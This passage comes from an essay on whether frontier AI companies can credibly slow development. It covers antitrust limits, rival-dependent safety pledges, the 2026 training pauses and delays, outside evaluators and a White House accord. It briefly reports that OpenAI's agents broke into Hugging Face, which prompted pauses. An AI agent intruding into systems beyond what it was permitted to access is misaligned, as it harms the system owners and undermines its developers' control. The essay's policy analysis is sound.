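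These views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because sharing a warning is different from agreeing to wait. Under government guidance from 2014, companies may usually share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that the guidance does not settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. A Senate proposal by Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same limit. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would protect companies that share information about losing control of AI, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. A company could warn its rivals of a danger but would still not know whether they would stop.

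Officials also have good reason to be careful with antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A company afraid of its own AI and one afraid of new competitors would both make this request, so it reveals little about their motives. AI companies could abuse talks about safety the way carmakers in Europe abused their work together on cleaner engines, when they agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the carmakers' fine at about a billion dollars.

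Congress could remove most of the legal problem by requiring every developer to stop when its models reached certain capabilities, because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The United States and China have no higher authority that could impose such a requirement on them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It suggested that this might apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the promise in arguing that cooperation between AI companies could prevent a race to the bottom.

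Keeping the promise would require a very large sacrifice, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to trigger it. A rival that wanted to prove it was close would have to reveal its best work to a competitor. Even if every developer made the same promise, none would have to stop as long as each believed it was ahead or the leader was careless. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken it.

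OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also makes the company's caution depend partly on other companies' behaviour. The framework sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for dangerous capabilities. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

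Arms control treaties contain similar clauses. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. A threat to leave can deter cheating if leaving would hurt the cheater. OpenAI's clause is a poor threat because weaker safeguards at OpenAI would do little to punish a careless rival and could endanger everyone else.

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed this pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

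The argument makes sense, because in a trust dilemma a player that expects its rivals to race should usually race too. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well, so anyone relying on its promises now has to ask whether they will last once they become hard to keep. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier change of this kind. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safety measures, including the tests that would warn it of danger, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having published those tests, and told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. In both cases the company published its promise and its revision, so outsiders could see the change but could not stop it.

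By June, Anthropic was offering a conditional promise instead. Felstead quotes its statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Every company could make such a promise and still race, since each could wait for the others to slow down first. The promise could support a pause only if the companies could reliably check on one another and agreed on when to stop.

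### The slowdowns of 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading developers at times slowed down without waiting for their rivals. These slowdowns and the accompanying pledges varied considerably in how much the developers gave up and whether anyone could check them.

| | **Cost to the companies** | **Depends on rivals?** | **Can outsiders check it?** | **Kept?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's training pauses** | Weeks of work on its best models | No | Very little | The main summer pauses ended within weeks |
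| **Anthropic's delay of its next model** | At least six weeks | No | Very little | Due to last until January |
| **Evaluators inside companies** | Some secrecy | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Employees' letter** | Almost nothing | Asks for joint action | It makes no promise | Does not apply |
| **White House accord** | Probably little | No | Deadlines, but not quality | First deadline is 31 December |

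OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident shook even Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI development. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the break-in it paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In September it announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models after further incidents, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

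These pauses support the view that a developer may hold back out of self-interest if it fears losing control of its own AI. But a developer may stop for a few weeks to fix a known fault without being willing to give up its lead because of a danger that has not yet appeared, which is much harder.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google was releasing new models in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic used the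 time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. But Anthropic also wanted to protect its model from theft, as even a company that didn't care about anyone else's safety would.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It finds one reason to believe the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and it had already told investors in its prospectus that it was delaying a model for more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for lying in a prospectus, while a government faces nothing similar for falsely telling a rival that it has delayed a weapon, so companies can sometimes make more believable statements than states can.

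Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it may use a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Even if AI could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The rule therefore matters most if self-improvement becomes very fast. Safety research is exempt, and for now Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

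### Letting outsiders in

Amodei had begun this campaign in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that developers first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

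A month later, six people from METR had Anthropic computers and office space, and could see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the design of the models, customers' data and legally privileged information remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly question the removals. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, welcomes the access but says it falls short of what the companies promised (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

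The companies had run into the same problem as states that negotiate over inspections. Information that reveals whether a model is dangerous can also help a competitor copy it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought a good deal of control over what evaluators could publish. Unlike Saddam Hussein, though, companies can have evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and a court can punish an evaluator that passes secrets to a rival. A more serious weakness of these evaluations is that each company chooses its own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend it.

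Companies also have to worry about their own staff. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to Fortune, the letter said that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. The companies gave up nothing by endorsing the letter, but the employees may have taken more of a risk by signing it. Almost a quarter of the 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) did not give their names.

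Skilled employees can pressure a developer because its rivals are eager to hire them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Governments rarely compete with an enemy for the same weapons scientists. The pressure on companies is strongest for practices they can adopt without falling behind.

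### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

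The accord brings every major American developer under the same commitments, which no company could have done alone. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Journalists will be able to find out easily whether each company has an auditor, but they will have more trouble finding out whether a company has ever delayed a model because the auditor objected, which would be much better evidence that the accord was working.

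### When companies stand for their countries

The US government could stop American companies from racing one another, but it also wants them to beat China. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its stated purpose was to ensure that America continues to lead the world, though it is also supposed to report on AI's risks. An official who thinks that slowing OpenAI would help DeepSeek will be reluctant to restrain American companies, even if all the companies would welcome a common rule.

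Companies have encouraged this way of thinking. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. Less than two months later, he co-wrote the proposal for MAIM, under which a state seeking AI dominance should expect sabotage. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

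Commercial competition can alarm a foreign government even if no company is thinking about that government. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each double their computing power to keep up with the other. Neither gains an advantage, but Beijing sees American computing power grow rapidly. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how Chinese military researchers already regarded Google DeepMind's success at Go as a sign of American state power. If Beijing responds by giving its own developers more money and chips, American companies can cite this as proof of a race and ask Washington for more help.

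Restraint can be misread in the same way. Amodei's September essay asked American companies to slow down, but it also supported keeping advanced chips from China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the response of the state-run Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China did not adopt the same rule, and each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. This gives him a reason to combine a slowdown with chip controls, but the controls make Beijing more likely to see the slowdown as a plan to stay ahead.

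Beijing most needs to know what the American government would do with American companies' models, and the companies' promises can't settle that either. A company may sincerely intend never to threaten another country, but a government that can make the company suspend a model may also find a way to make it hand one over.
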